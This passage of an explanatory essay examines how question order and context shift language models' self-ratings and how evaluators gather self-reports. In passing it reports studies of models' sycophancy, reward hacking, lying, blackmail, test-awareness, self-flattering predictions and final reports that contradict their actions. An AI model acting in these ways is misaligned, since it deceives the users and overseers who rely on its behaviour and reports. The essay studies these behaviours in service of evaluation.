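GPT-3.5's accuracy did not follow the same pattern. On nine difficult tasks, it averaged 56.6% with the original prompt, 60.0% with encouragement, 58.4% with provocation and 58.5% with criticism. Nearly all of the gain from criticism came from one task about tracking shuffled objects. If a critical phrase lowers the model's self-rating, the drop is therefore unwarranted, because the model performs about the same or slightly better.

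The word "more" in "more mistakes" implies that the model has already made some, so even this criticism conveys some information about performance. A cleaner experiment would vary tone and results independently. After five random statistics problems, a tester could tell the model that it solved either four or one, in a friendly or hostile message. By the benchmark, the rating should be 80% after four successes and 68% after one, regardless of tone.

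A model's estimate can also depend on what it is asked to look for. Kaddour and colleagues asked some reviewers of finished solutions to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for working solutions and 12 for faulty ones, so the instruction made it more pessimistic without helping it find the failures. A simple statistical correction of its original estimates improved calibration much more. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for working solutions and 18 for faulty ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These two models may have found real faults, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

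### From single tasks to a whole domain

In the experiments on contracts, past scores and long tasks, models assessed one task or answer at a time. To be consistent, a model that lowers its estimates for typical Python tasks by 5 points on average must also lower its global rating for Python by 5 points, but in practice it might not.

The contracts were also unusual tasks, because Barkan and colleagues left out the 676 BigCodeBench tasks that were in neither pool, more than half of the benchmark. A model that failed half of its contracts therefore shouldn't conclude that it fails half of all Python tasks. Because each contract was a task that either every model or no model could solve, a model could also score well on discrimination by knowing what is hard for language models in general, without knowing anything specific to itself.

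Yin and colleagues come closer to measuring a global self-assessment, because they had models estimate their accuracy in whole subjects. In each session, a model answered 50 questions and a simulated user commented on the answers. The user sometimes approved a wrong answer, questioned a right one or gave no clear verdict. Afterwards, the model used the history to estimate its accuracy in each subject during that session.

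For 15 of the 18 models, these estimates were less accurate than the ones they had given with no history. GLM-5's average error per subject rose from 10 to 43 points, and GPT-5.5's from 14 to 16. The three models that improved were Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, whose error fell from 28 to 18 points. All three had started more than 20 points too high or too low on average, but so had three of the models that got worse.

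Poor feedback explains much of this. Yin and colleagues gave three models a fixed set of 398 questions with correct marks, and GPT-5.5's average error was only about 1 point. When they reversed 30% of the marks, it rose to about 29 points. Taking the marks at face value would produce an error of nearly that size. If a model is right 93% of the time, the share of its answers marked correct would be

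0.93 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.3 = 67%,

which is 26 points too low. A model that knew how often the marks were wrong could correct for this: (0.672 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 93%. So a large fall after bad marks is warranted only if the marks are reliable.

Weaker models can also make mistakes when they add up reliable marks. With correct marks, Qwen2.5-7B's error was still about 17 points. When the researchers supplied the accuracy figures, all 18 models, including Qwen2.5-7B, could repeat them perfectly. A tester with reliable marks can therefore calculate a model's accuracy and put it in the prompt, but a rating that repeats this figure gives the tester no new information.

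## Whether seeing the test items makes a self-report more accurate

A model might rate itself more accurately after seeing some of the test items, even if it receives no marks, because it no longer has to guess what they are like. But the items would also help anyone predict how AI systems in general will do, so a more accurate rating doesn't necessarily show that the model knows anything about itself.

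Blandfort and Pawar designed their study to tell these explanations apart. They gave models different amounts of information about a test, asked them to predict their own results, and compared these predictions with others that required no self-knowledge.

### Predicting one's own results

The study used nine evaluations. One measures accuracy on MMLU questions. The others measure how often a model does each of the following:

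- abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy)
- picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points (reward hacking)
- uses a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaks an airline's rules when a customer insists
- hands that customer over to a human
- lies under pressure
- favours some applicants over others because of age, race or sex
- takes a seriously harmful action, such as blackmail, in an invented workplace

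Each evaluation has several conditions, and the researchers measured a rate for each one. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a condition is one MMLU subject, and the rate is the share of correct answers in that subject that the model gives up under pressure. The researchers tested six small or medium-sized models, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

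Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions in three ways. The correlation between predicted and measured rates shows whether a model predicts higher rates for the conditions where the measured rates are higher. The mean absolute error is the average size of the mistakes. The signed bias is the average of predicted rate minus measured rate, so it is negative when the predictions are too low on average.

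These scores can conflict. Suppose a model solves 85% of problems in probability, 75% in regression, 70% in sampling and 50% in estimation theory. The table shows the scores for three invented sets of predictions, with the topics in the same order.

| Predictions | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 85, 80, 60% | 1.00 | 10 points | +10 points |
| 80, 80, 80, 80% | 0 | 12.5 points | +10 points |
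| 60, 70, 70, 80% | −0.97 | 15 points | 0 points |

The correlation is undefined when every prediction is the same, so the researchers scored those cases as zero. Like AUROC, the correlation stays the same if every prediction rises by 10 points, so a model's predictions can get much better at identifying its weaker topics while remaining just as overconfident.

### From a description to the exact items

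The least informative version of the prompt gave the model a short description of a situation and a question such as "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you change your answer?" Another version also included the model's measured rates in other conditions. The most informative version included an exact item from the evaluation, and the model predicted its own result on that item. The researchers did this for up to 20 items per condition, each in a separate prompt, and averaged the predictions.

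The table gives the results over all nine evaluations, or eight for the versions with measured rates. It includes the controls, in which the researchers asked about AI agents in general or used another model's answers.

| Information in the prompt | Whose prediction, and about whom | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The model, about itself | +0.04 | 25 points | −19 points |
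| Description | The model, about AI in general | +0.16 | 27 points | −7 points |
| Measured rates | The model, about itself | +0.19 | – | – |
| Measured rates | An outside model, about this one | +0.28 | – | – |
| Exact items | The model, about itself | +0.24 | 23 points | −9 points |
| Exact items | The model, about AI in general | +0.28 | 24 points | −2 points |
| Exact items | Other models, about themselves | +0.35 | 22 points | −8 points |

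Seeing the items clearly helped models tell the conditions apart but barely changed the models' average error. The correlation improved but was still modest. The median prediction from exact items achieved only 27% of the highest possible correlation, which is below 1 because the measured rates contain some noise.

The improvement came from the items, not from a better understanding of how the test worked. In a separate check on the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar added a full explanation of the test without any items. This did not improve the correlation, but adding the items raised it by 0.24 compared with the explanation.

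The experiment measured how useful the information in an item was, not an order effect, because the item was part of the question and the model did not answer it first. The model also did not give a single overall judgment after seeing all 20 items. Blandfort and Pawar suggest comparing that format with the average of separate predictions, but have not yet done so.

The MMLU accuracy evaluation is the closest to a rating of statistical ability. When the models saw the exact items instead of a description, the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.43, and their predictions went from an average of 8 points too low to 7 points too high. This rise of about 15 points resembles the gap that Gigerenzer and his colleagues found between people's estimated totals and their confidence in single answers, and it may have a similar explanation.

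### What the controls rule out

A model's predictions did not get worse when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. They should have if the items helped because the model recognised the ones that it in particular tends to fail. The correlation was 0.03 higher for the general question, with a 95% interval from 0.03 lower to 0.10 higher.

A model could still have imagined itself in the situation and reported the result as a fact about AI agents, especially because the rest of the prompt addressed it as "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the instructions in the third person for the smaller models, leaving only the items unchanged. The correlations were 0.37 for the question about the model itself and 0.38 for the question about AI in general.

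The control with other models tests whether a model's answer about itself contains information that other models' answers lack. The researchers asked every other model about itself, averaged the answers, and found that this average predicted the original model's behaviour better than its own answer did. But averaging reduces noise, which gives the other models an advantage. In a fairer comparison between single models, a model's predictions correlated on average at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's.

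The outside model in the table, Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of the measured rates than the models those rates described, so a model does not seem to have a special ability to interpret its own record. Claude Sonnet 4 might have been better at reading such records in general, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. The correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

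A lack of self-knowledge is easiest to detect when models differ. In the MMLU accuracy evaluation, they hardly did, because the subjects that were hard for one model were usually hard for the rest. The average accuracy of the other models in each subject correlated at 0.83 with a given model's accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the variation that is specific to one model as

share = 1 − (r / c)²,

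where r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the highest correlation that noise permits. If c were 0.85, for example, the share would be 1 − (0.83 / 0.85)², or about 5%. Their estimate for accuracy is about 4%, so a model that knew itself perfectly could barely have shown it there.

The evaluation of bias between applicants is a better test because about three quarters of its reliable variation is specific to individual models. But when models saw the exact items, the correlation was 0.26 whether the question was about the model itself or about AI in general.

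These results compare conditions, so they do not establish whether a model knows how good it is overall. Blandfort and Pawar point out that replacing a model's self-reports with those of the other models leaves the average bias almost the same. This is weak evidence on that question, because swapping answers among the same models hardly changes the overall average. Suppose two models both solve 80% of problems, and one predicts 70% and the other 90%. The average bias is zero before and after they exchange predictions, although neither model would have given the other's answer.

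### A favourable bias

The one consistent effect of naming the model was to make the predictions more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI in general, by 15 points when they had only a description and by 9 points when they had the items. For accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, by 7 points with a description and by 2 points with the items.

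The more flattering prediction was not always the less accurate one, as the signed biases show:

| Evaluation | Description, itself | Description, AI in general | Items, itself | Items, AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | −8 | −15 | +7 | +5 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 | −9 | −1 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −21 | −16 |
| Forbidden tools | −42 | −35 | −29 | −19 |
| Airline rules | −12 | −5 | −1 | +6 |
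| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | +15 | +28 |
| Harmful workplace actions | −33 | −17 | −33 | −18 |

When given only a description, models were nearly right on average about their own reward hacking but greatly overestimated it in AI systems generally. When they saw the test items, they underestimated both. For lying, seeing the items turned a large underestimate into an overestimate, and the prediction about the model itself was closer to the truth. A fixed correction for flattery therefore can't be relied on to make a self-report accurate, and showing the items doesn't always reduce the error.

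The bias may arise partly because "would you?" sounds like a question about intentions. When the smaller models had only a description, 72% of their predictions about themselves were exactly 0, compared with 49% of their predictions about a generic agent. A prediction of 0 may mean "I would not", which is a sensible statement of intent but a poor estimate of how often it would happen. A question about the percentage of problems solved does not sound like a question about intentions, which might help explain why the flattering shift was smaller for accuracy. This shift requires no earlier questions, unlike the flattering answers that models give after recognising a personality questionnaire.

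### A shared sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting also showed models the items, but asked for a yes or no about each one. For a prospective judgment, they asked the model whether it could answer a question it had not yet tried, for example "Can you answer this without the context paragraph?" For a counterfactual judgment, they asked a model that had already answered correctly with all the information whether it could have done so without the paragraph.

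Four of the six benchmarks supplied 1,000 items each: SQuAD (general knowledge, after the researchers removed the reading passages), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), LegalBench (law) and Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics). MATH supplied 500 mathematics problems, and SciCode supplied 421 scientific programming tasks. Every benchmark had both kinds of judgment except LegalBench, which had only prospective judgments.

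An ordinary correlation between two models' answers would understate how much their judgments agree. If one model answers yes to 80 of 100 items and another answers yes to 40, all among the first model's 80, the ordinary correlation is 0.41. Yet the two models could rank the items identically and differ only in how easy an item must be for them to answer yes. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which treats each yes or no as a continuous judgment that falls above or below a threshold.

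On SQuAD, one factor explained about 55% of the variation in the models' underlying confidence. The models largely agreed about which questions looked difficult and differed mainly in their thresholds. Agreement was also strong on the academic and legal questions. The pattern was less clear in mathematics and programming, where the statistical assumptions did not hold.

A shared sense of difficulty is useful if it matches the real difficulty, but the match was poor on the items that mattered most. The shared confidence factor correlated at 0.59 with a similar factor for actual performance across all SQuAD items, but at 0.23 when the researchers left out the items on which nearly all models agreed or nearly all performed alike.

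Moran and Whiting then tested whether the remaining differences in confidence reflected self-knowledge. If they did, a model that expected to solve an item should succeed more often than one that did not. They measured the relationship between confidence and success with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when it is perfect. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, and the relationship disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy. MATH was the exception, with an average of 0.072, because reasoning models solved many of the problems before giving their judgment.

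The researchers also asked a typical model the same confidence question 20 times and used its share of yes answers to predict which items it would get right. The average judgment of all the models predicted this better in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, for instance, AUROC was 0.62 with the model's own judgments and 0.75 with the average.

Models' reasoning may nevertheless contain information about their chances of success that their yes-or-no judgments don't use. A simple statistical model counted features of the question and of the reasoning that preceded each judgment, including words such as "maybe" and "stuck". On the legal questions, it predicted Gemini Flash's successes with an AUROC of 0.79, while Gemini Flash's own judgments scored 0.47, slightly below chance. But the statistical model had learned from marked answers which features accompany mistakes, information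 that Gemini Flash was not given.

The main analysis used one yes or no per item, so it would have missed small differences in confidence. Graded answers still need a control. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) gave models four MMLU questions with the answers and asked them to rank the questions by how difficult they would find them. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning models did no better than comparable models without reasoning. Such rankings may depend entirely on difficulty that all models share, and the researchers did not ask the models how hard the questions would be for other AI systems.

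### Evidence that models know something about themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for self-knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 70B to predict properties of its own responses, and trained GPT-4o to predict them from the same record of Llama's behaviour. If the record contained all the useful information, GPT-4o should have done as well, but Llama was more accurate by 17 percentage points. The researchers concluded that Llama had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer could not obtain. The ability was weak before the fine-tuning and did not extend to more complex tasks.

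*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model does without looking inward, because the two may differ in their training data and in how they learn. A model is also more similar to itself than to any other model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models predicted similar models better, with no further advantage for predicting themselves. The paper accepts that models have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but not that these results show models are aware of their own processing.

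Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training on four models and confirmed that it works for single responses. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its next response rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across whole conditions rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A global self-assessment covers performance over many problems, so success at predicting one response is not good evidence that the global assessment is accurate. When they instead trained models on the models' own measured rates, the training also changed the models' behaviour, so some of the new self-descriptions partly described the model as it was before training.

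Later studies have reached different conclusions, depending on what the model has to report:

- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their internal computations did so better than other models trained for the same purpose, even more capable ones.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations written by other models. This was also true of Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden reasoning that they could have consulted.
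- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model was as good at predicting the other as the other was at predicting itself.
- *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to write a sentence and judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. Other models made the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), they did just as well. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was.

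The most relevant positive result is about predicting whether an answer will be correct. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained readouts to predict from a model's activations, before it answered, whether it would be right. They compared these with readouts that used another model's activations for the same question. Over all questions, the other model's activations were usually about as useful. But the three models they tested agreed in being right or wrong on roughly 80% of the factual questions, so a readout that could predict the other model's correctness would usually be right about the first model too.

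The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations had a statistically significant advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The size of this advantage is hard to interpret, because on these questions any sign that the other model will succeed is misleading about the first. Still, the advantage suggests that models contain some information about their own factual knowledge. Their activations showed no such advantage in mathematics, which is closer to the statistics example.

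Information available to an internal readout may not affect what a model says about itself, but Blandfort and Pawar found a hint that some of it does. In a preliminary test, they showed smaller models exact MMLU items and asked how another model, identified by name, would do. The smaller models' predictions correlated at 0.28 with their own accuracy and at 0.21 with the named model's accuracy. Reading an item may start some of the processing needed to answer it, which would then influence the prediction. In the final test, however, models' predictions about themselves correlated only slightly more strongly with their own MMLU accuracy (0.43) than with other models' (0.40).

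### Asking about AI in general after the probes

A tester can use the same control to investigate the fall from 80% to 65% after five hard statistics problems. The tester would ask the global question about the model itself in half of the conversations and about "capable language models in general" in the other half. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers.

| Who the question is about | Baseline | After hard problems: result 1 | After hard problems: result 2 |
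|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Language models in general | 78% | 63% | 76% |

In result 1, the problems changed the model's assessment of the subject or of AI systems as a whole, and its rating of itself fell as a result. In result 2, the change is mostly in the model's assessment of itself. Even then, a small fall in the general rating would be reasonable, because one model's failures are some evidence about similar models.

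To separate the effect of seeing the problems from the effect of attempting them, the tester could add conversations in which the prompt includes the five problems as examples and the model does not solve them. If the model's self-rating falls to 66% in these conversations, seeing the problems explains nearly all of the change, and attempting them explains only the remaining percentage point.

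## What order effects mean for self-reports used in evaluations

A tester who knows that hard problems lower a model's self-rating from 80% to 65% still has to decide whether either number is useful, which depends on how reliable and valid the rating is.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when only irrelevant things change, such as the wording of a question or the order of the answer options. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, give astrological signs as an example of an invalid measure, because they don't predict how people behave. Astrological signs are very reliable, though, since a person's sign will be the same on every questionnaire.

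A self-rating can have the same problem. Suppose a model solves 70% of university-level statistics problems but rates itself at 80% whatever came earlier in the conversation, so its rating is stable but always 10 points too high. A second model has the same ability and the same baseline rating. A tester gives it five randomly drawn problems and tells it that it solved three. By the simple benchmark for warranted updates, its rating should fall to (16 + 3) / 25 = 76%, which is closer to the truth. A tester who looked only at stability would prefer the first model, although the second makes better use of evidence.

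An order effect suggests that a self-rating is unreliable only when the earlier questions are irrelevant to it. If an AI system is rating its ability at statistics, its rating should usually change after five marked statistics problems, but not after five requests to summarise passages about canals.

Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions of their own behaviour from a short description bore almost no relation to what the models actually did. The predictions were nevertheless split-half reliable, meaning that one half of the data gave much the same results as the other.

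Li and colleagues made an early comparison between what models report and what they do. Nine models rated their confidence, from 0 to 100, in handling six kinds of request that are difficult or impossible for a language model, such as retrieving live data. The researchers then gave the models 930 requests of these kinds and measured how often they answered without admitting their limitations. GPT-4's ratings generally matched its answers. Mixtral-8x7b reported no confidence in handling images and other non-text data, but it answered more than half of those requests.

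Mixtral's report described its ability reasonably well, since it can process only text, but poorly predicted what it would do, so a self-report can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Li and colleagues also reversed the statements, so that a model that is 100% confident it can do something should be 0% confident that it cannot. For several models, including ChatGPT and Mistral-7b, answers to the two versions agreed little better than chance.

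### How evaluators collect self-reports

Anthropic now uses self-reports extensively in its system cards, which describe its tests of new models. Many of these self-reports are part of "model welfare" assessments, which consider whether a model might have experiences or interests that matter morally and, if so, how well it is doing.

For its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another Claude model interview Mythos Preview about 17 aspects of its situation, such as its lack of long-term memory, with about 50 interviews on each. At the end of each interview, Mythos Preview gave its overall view, suggested an improvement, and rated its uncertainty and its feelings about the subject on seven-point scales. Anthropic describes no rating from before the interview, so there is no baseline for measuring how much the conversation changed the answer.

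To control for leading questions, Anthropic told some interviewers to lead the model towards positive answers and others towards negative ones, then compared the average ratings. The difference was 0.85 points in the June assessment of Claude Mythos 5, 0.58 in the July assessment of Claude Opus 5 and 0.69 in the September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. But an interviewer with no such instructions can still ask fair questions in an order that favours one answer, and this test would not detect that.

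During training, Anthropic also asks unfinished versions of its models a fixed set of 41 questions, "both individually and consecutively". This is close to an order experiment. If a question comes 30th in the series, comparing the model's answer there with its answer to the same question alone shows the combined effect of the 29 earlier questions and the longer conversation. But Anthropic does not compare the two formats in its account of the results for Opus 5.

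Even the questions that Anthropic asks individually come after a document explaining the purpose of the interview. Such an introduction can matter. In the assessment of Mythos 5, internal readouts of emotion became more positive when Anthropic introduced the questions as an interview by its welfare team.

Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, conducted 259 manual interviews with two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview. It found the model much less suggestible on topics related to AI welfare than Claude Opus 4, an earlier model. Mythos Preview's reports of which tasks it prefers were also largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its behaviour. Question order is hard to balance in such interviews because a human interviewer usually chooses each question in response to the last answer.

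Consistent answers may also be a product of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, warns in *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* that a developer who relies on self-reports and emotion readouts may end up optimising those instead of welfare. In *Claude Opus 5*, he adds that the newer model seems better at giving the right answers to test questions. If training taught a model a standard answer, its reports would become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

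Anthropic has some evidence that Mythos Preview isn't reciting a memorised script when it answers questions about its circumstances. No five-word sequence appeared in more than 8% of its responses, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 began 54% of its responses with the same five words. But Mythos Preview could still have acquired its opinions in training, since a model can express the same opinion in many different ways.

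Other self-reports are about a single conversation. Anthropic added a question to the end of test transcripts asking Mythos 5 how likely it was that the conversation was an artificial test. The question has to come last because the model is judging the conversation before it. Anthropic notes that asking may raise the estimate, since a model that had not suspected a test might conclude that it was in one after being told to think about it. To allow for this, an evaluator can ask the same question after real conversations and compare the answers, as Anthropic did with real coding sessions.

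Anthropic can directly test the validity of a model's reports about misconduct by comparing them with records of what the model did. Anthropic used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted its actions. But these reports came at the end of ordinary tasks, so they do not establish how a model would respond if asked to admit misconduct, or whether earlier questions about honesty would change its response.

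### The absolute level

The most demanding use of a self-rating is to treat its level as a measurement, so that 80% means the model solves about 80% of problems. An order effect is then an error in the result unless the evidence justifies the change in rating. Averaging over different question orders does not help, because the average depends on the mixture of easy and hard problems put before the question, and no mixture is the correct one. Ratings of 80%, 88% and 65% average about 78%, but without the 88% given after easy problems, the average is about 73%.

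The tester has to compare the rating with measured accuracy. If marking every subject is too expensive, they can mark some and see how far the model's ratings usually are from its measured accuracy. Suppose the ratings for 20 subjects are wrong by 9 points on average, in either direction. A rating of 80% in a similar but unmarked subject could then easily be 9 points off. This works only if the tester collects all the ratings in the same way, with the same material before the question.

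A level can depend heavily on context even when a model seems very consistent. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between an improvement in its own circumstances and a small benefit to a user, such as saving several hours of work. Over 30 versions of each choice, with different wordings and option orders, the model disagreed with its own most common answer only 8% of the time. But the introduction to the question made a large difference to how often models chose the improvement for themselves:

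| Introduction | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 47% | 40% |
| The question comes from Anthropic's welfare team | 83% | 80% | 45% |
| Training may have led models to undervalue their own welfare | 91% | 90% | 57% |

(In one passage, Anthropic swaps the last two figures for Mythos Preview. The table's order fits the other models and Anthropic's statement that the models' ranking never changed.) These figures describe choices rather than ratings of ability, and the introduction was not a series of questions. Still, a reader who saw only the 8% might have expected the level to be much more stable than it was.

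Documents may have a similar effect. In automated interviews, Opus 5 put the probability that its interests matter morally at 41% on average. In three interviews where it also had extensive documents about its situation, its estimates ranged from 15% to 35%. Anthropic suggests that Opus 5 may have anchored on Mythos 5's answers, which it could read in an earlier system card. Those answers averaged 24% in the automated interviews. The documents may also have contained good reasons for a lower estimate. Nobody can measure the true probability, so we can't check which estimates are better.

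### A ranking of domains

A tester may only want to know where a model is strongest. A ranking survives an order effect that moves every rating by the same amount, but probes often come from only one domain. In this invented example, a tester sets five hard statistics problems before asking about three subjects:

| Subject | Baseline rating | After hard statistics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 80% | 65% |
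| Law | 76% | 75% |
| Chemistry | 70% | 69% |

Statistics falls from first place to last, although the tester has learned nothing about law or chemistry. The simplest remedy is to ask about each subject in a new conversation, with no probes. If the tester wants probes, every subject needs the same number, with problems chosen at random from that subject.

When all the ratings come from one conversation, the order of the subjects also matters. Three rotations (statistics–law–chemistry, law–chemistry–statistics and chemistry–statistics–law) put each subject in each position once. But law comes directly after statistics in two of them, and statistics never comes directly after law. Using all six possible orders removes this imbalance.

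Asking for comparisons may work better than asking for percentages. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only descriptions, direct percentages had a correlation of 0.06 with accuracy across MMLU subjects. When they asked models to choose between two situations at a time, the correlation was 0.29. The advantage disappeared when the models saw the exact test items.

Even a correct ranking may reflect only which subjects are hard for all AI systems, so the tester should ask the same question about language models in general. The tester should also compare the ranking with measured accuracy in at least a few subjects.

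### A comparison between models

Anthropic says in its assessment of Mythos 5 that it has more confidence in comparisons between models than in most individual results. This is sensible if the context affects every model in the same way. If two models both lower their ratings by 15 points after hard problems, the difference between them is unchanged. In this invented example, only one model shifts:

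| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rating | 80% | 75% |
| Rating after the same hard problems | 65% | 74% |
| Measured accuracy | 70% | 60% |

Model A rates itself higher than Model B at baseline but lower after the problems, even though A's measured accuracy is higher. A's rating may have fallen below B's because A noticed its mistakes and B did not, so comparing self-ratings after hard problems can penalise the model that judges its own work better.

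To find out whether a comparison is safe, the tester needs ratings from both models with and without the probes. The difference between the shifts is

(65 − 80) − (74 − 75) = −14 points.

If the probes shift both models' self-reports by about the same amount, the comparison between the models does not depend on whether the probes came first. If the difference between the shifts is larger than the baseline difference between the models, as it is here, the tester should report both rankings and use measured accuracy to decide between them.

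The ratings in Anthropic's interviews are close enough for this to matter:

| Model | Average rating (1 to 7) | Difference between positive and negative interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.66 | 0.58 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4.51 | 0.85 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 4.41 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.38 | 0.57 |

The highest and lowest average ratings differ by 0.28 points, while a leading interviewer can change any model's rating by at least twice that. The size of this effect varies by model, so it does not cancel out when models are compared. Suppose leading interviewers move each model's rating equally far in both directions. With a negative interviewer, Mythos 5 would then average 4.51 − 0.85/2 = 4.09 and Opus 4.8 would average 4.38 − 0.57/2 = 4.10, so Mythos 5 would lose its lead. The interviewers had instructions to be leading, so ordinary differences in questioning should have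 smaller effects.

### A change between versions

Developers also compare a model's self-ratings before and after an update. If the old version gives 65% after five hard problems and the new one gives 74%, the new version may be better at statistics. It may also be equally good but less likely to lower its rating after a failure.

A tester can separate these explanations by giving both versions the same five solutions, presented as the model's own work and marked wrong. If the old version's rating still falls by 15 points and the new version's by 6, the versions respond differently to the same evidence. If both ratings fall by the same amount, the original difference probably came from what the two versions wrote when they attempted the problems. Measured accuracy will show whether the new version is better.

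The method of questioning must stay the same too. Claude Opus 4.8 interviewed Mythos 5 for the June assessment, and Claude Opus 4.7 interviewed Mythos 5.1 for the September one. The average ratings Anthropic reports for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are each the same to two decimal places in June and September, which suggests that Anthropic reused the older results instead of repeating those interviews with the September interviewer. If so, the change of interviewer could explain part of the difference between the ratings of Mythos 5 (4.51) and Mythos 5.1 (4.41). Having Opus 4.7 interview Mythos 5 would settle this.

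Anthropic avoids some of these problems by asking unfinished models the same set of questions throughout training. On a ten-point scale, Opus 5's acceptance of training and changes to its values fell from 7.4 to 6.3 during reinforcement learning, when the model learns from rewards. A change in the questions cannot explain the fall, but the model's earlier answers might have begun to influence its later ones more strongly. Anthropic could rule that out by showing that the fall is the same whether it asks the questions individually or consecutively. Anthropic offers another possibility, that shifts in Opus 5's views of its circumstances are related to more general shifts in its tone over the same period.

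### Whether to ask first, last or not at all

The main argument for asking the general question first is that the tester's choice of probes then cannot influence the answer. Every model receives the same short prompt, so this order is a good way to compare models or track versions.

The baseline rating can itself be wrong, so a later rating that differs from it is not necessarily less accurate. In the statistics example, the baseline is 10 points too high, and it may describe AI systems in general better than it describes this one. Asking for a rating can also change the state being rated, so even the baseline may not reflect that state as it was before the question. In *Don't Ask*, even where ratings had a clear positive relationship with internal readouts from before the question, the readouts explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings on average.

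A defender of this position can reply that a baseline only has to be a common reference point, just as sea level is useful for measuring heights even though it isn't the bottom of the sea. That is a good reply if a tester wants to measure differences, but it does not make the 80% accurate.

Asking for the self-assessment last helps because the model has already attempted problems, which give it examples of what "university-level statistics" means and some evidence about how well it does.

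Asking an AI system to rate itself after it attempts a set of problems lets whoever chooses the problems influence the rating. A developer who wants a high rating can set easy problems, and a critic can set hard ones. Choosing problems at random and marking the answers would prevent this, but the marks would also give the tester a direct estimate of accuracy, leaving little need for the self-rating.

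Asking last is much easier to justify when the question is about the conversation itself, such as whether it looks like a test or whether the model broke a rule. A late rating of a whole domain is mainly useful for studying how the model responds to evidence.

Others would avoid self-reports wherever they can measure behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar's results support this. The average measured behaviour of other models correlated at 0.53 with a model's behaviour, more than twice the correlation for the model's own predictions from the exact test items.

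People often want self-reports because the behaviour is hard to measure. Harmful actions may be rare, long tasks are expensive to test, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Substitute tests may not help much. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from their descriptions and measured what the models did in them. The average correlation with behaviour in the original evaluations was only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 for harmful actions in an invented workplace. Answers about welfare are even harder to check because there is no agreed behaviour to measure.

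These difficulties are reasons to collect self-reports, but they do not make the reports more accurate. A worrying report is easy to obtain and can help an evaluator decide what to investigate. A reassuring one is weaker evidence, especially since models tend to describe their own behaviour favourably. For statistics, where marking a few hundred problems is practical, evaluators who want to know how good the model is should measure its accuracy instead of relying on its self-rating.

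### What a report should disclose

Readers cannot judge a self-rating without knowing how the tester obtained it. A report should give:

- the model version and settings, including whether memory and hidden reasoning were on
- the exact question, the answer scale and the order of any options
- everything that came before the question, including system prompts, documents, earlier questions and the model's answers
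- whether each rating came from a new conversation, and how many conversations and wordings the tester used
- how the tester chose the probes, whether the model learned its results, and what those results were
- the ratings with no probes, with probes and with neutral filler, along with their spread
- how often the model refused to give a rating in each condition
- measured performance in the same domain, or a statement that none is available
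- the purpose of the rating, such as comparing two models

Refusals alone can shift the average rating. Suppose half of the conversations would produce a rating of 90% and half a rating of 70%, for an average of 80%. If hard problems lead the model to refuse in all the conversations that would have produced 70%, the average rises to 90% even though no individual rating has changed.

When an evaluation uses interviews, the report should also name the interviewer model, include its instructions and state whether the general question came before or after the others. If the interviewer chose its own follow-up questions, the full transcripts are the only complete record of their order.

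For the statistics example, most of the results would fit in a short paragraph:

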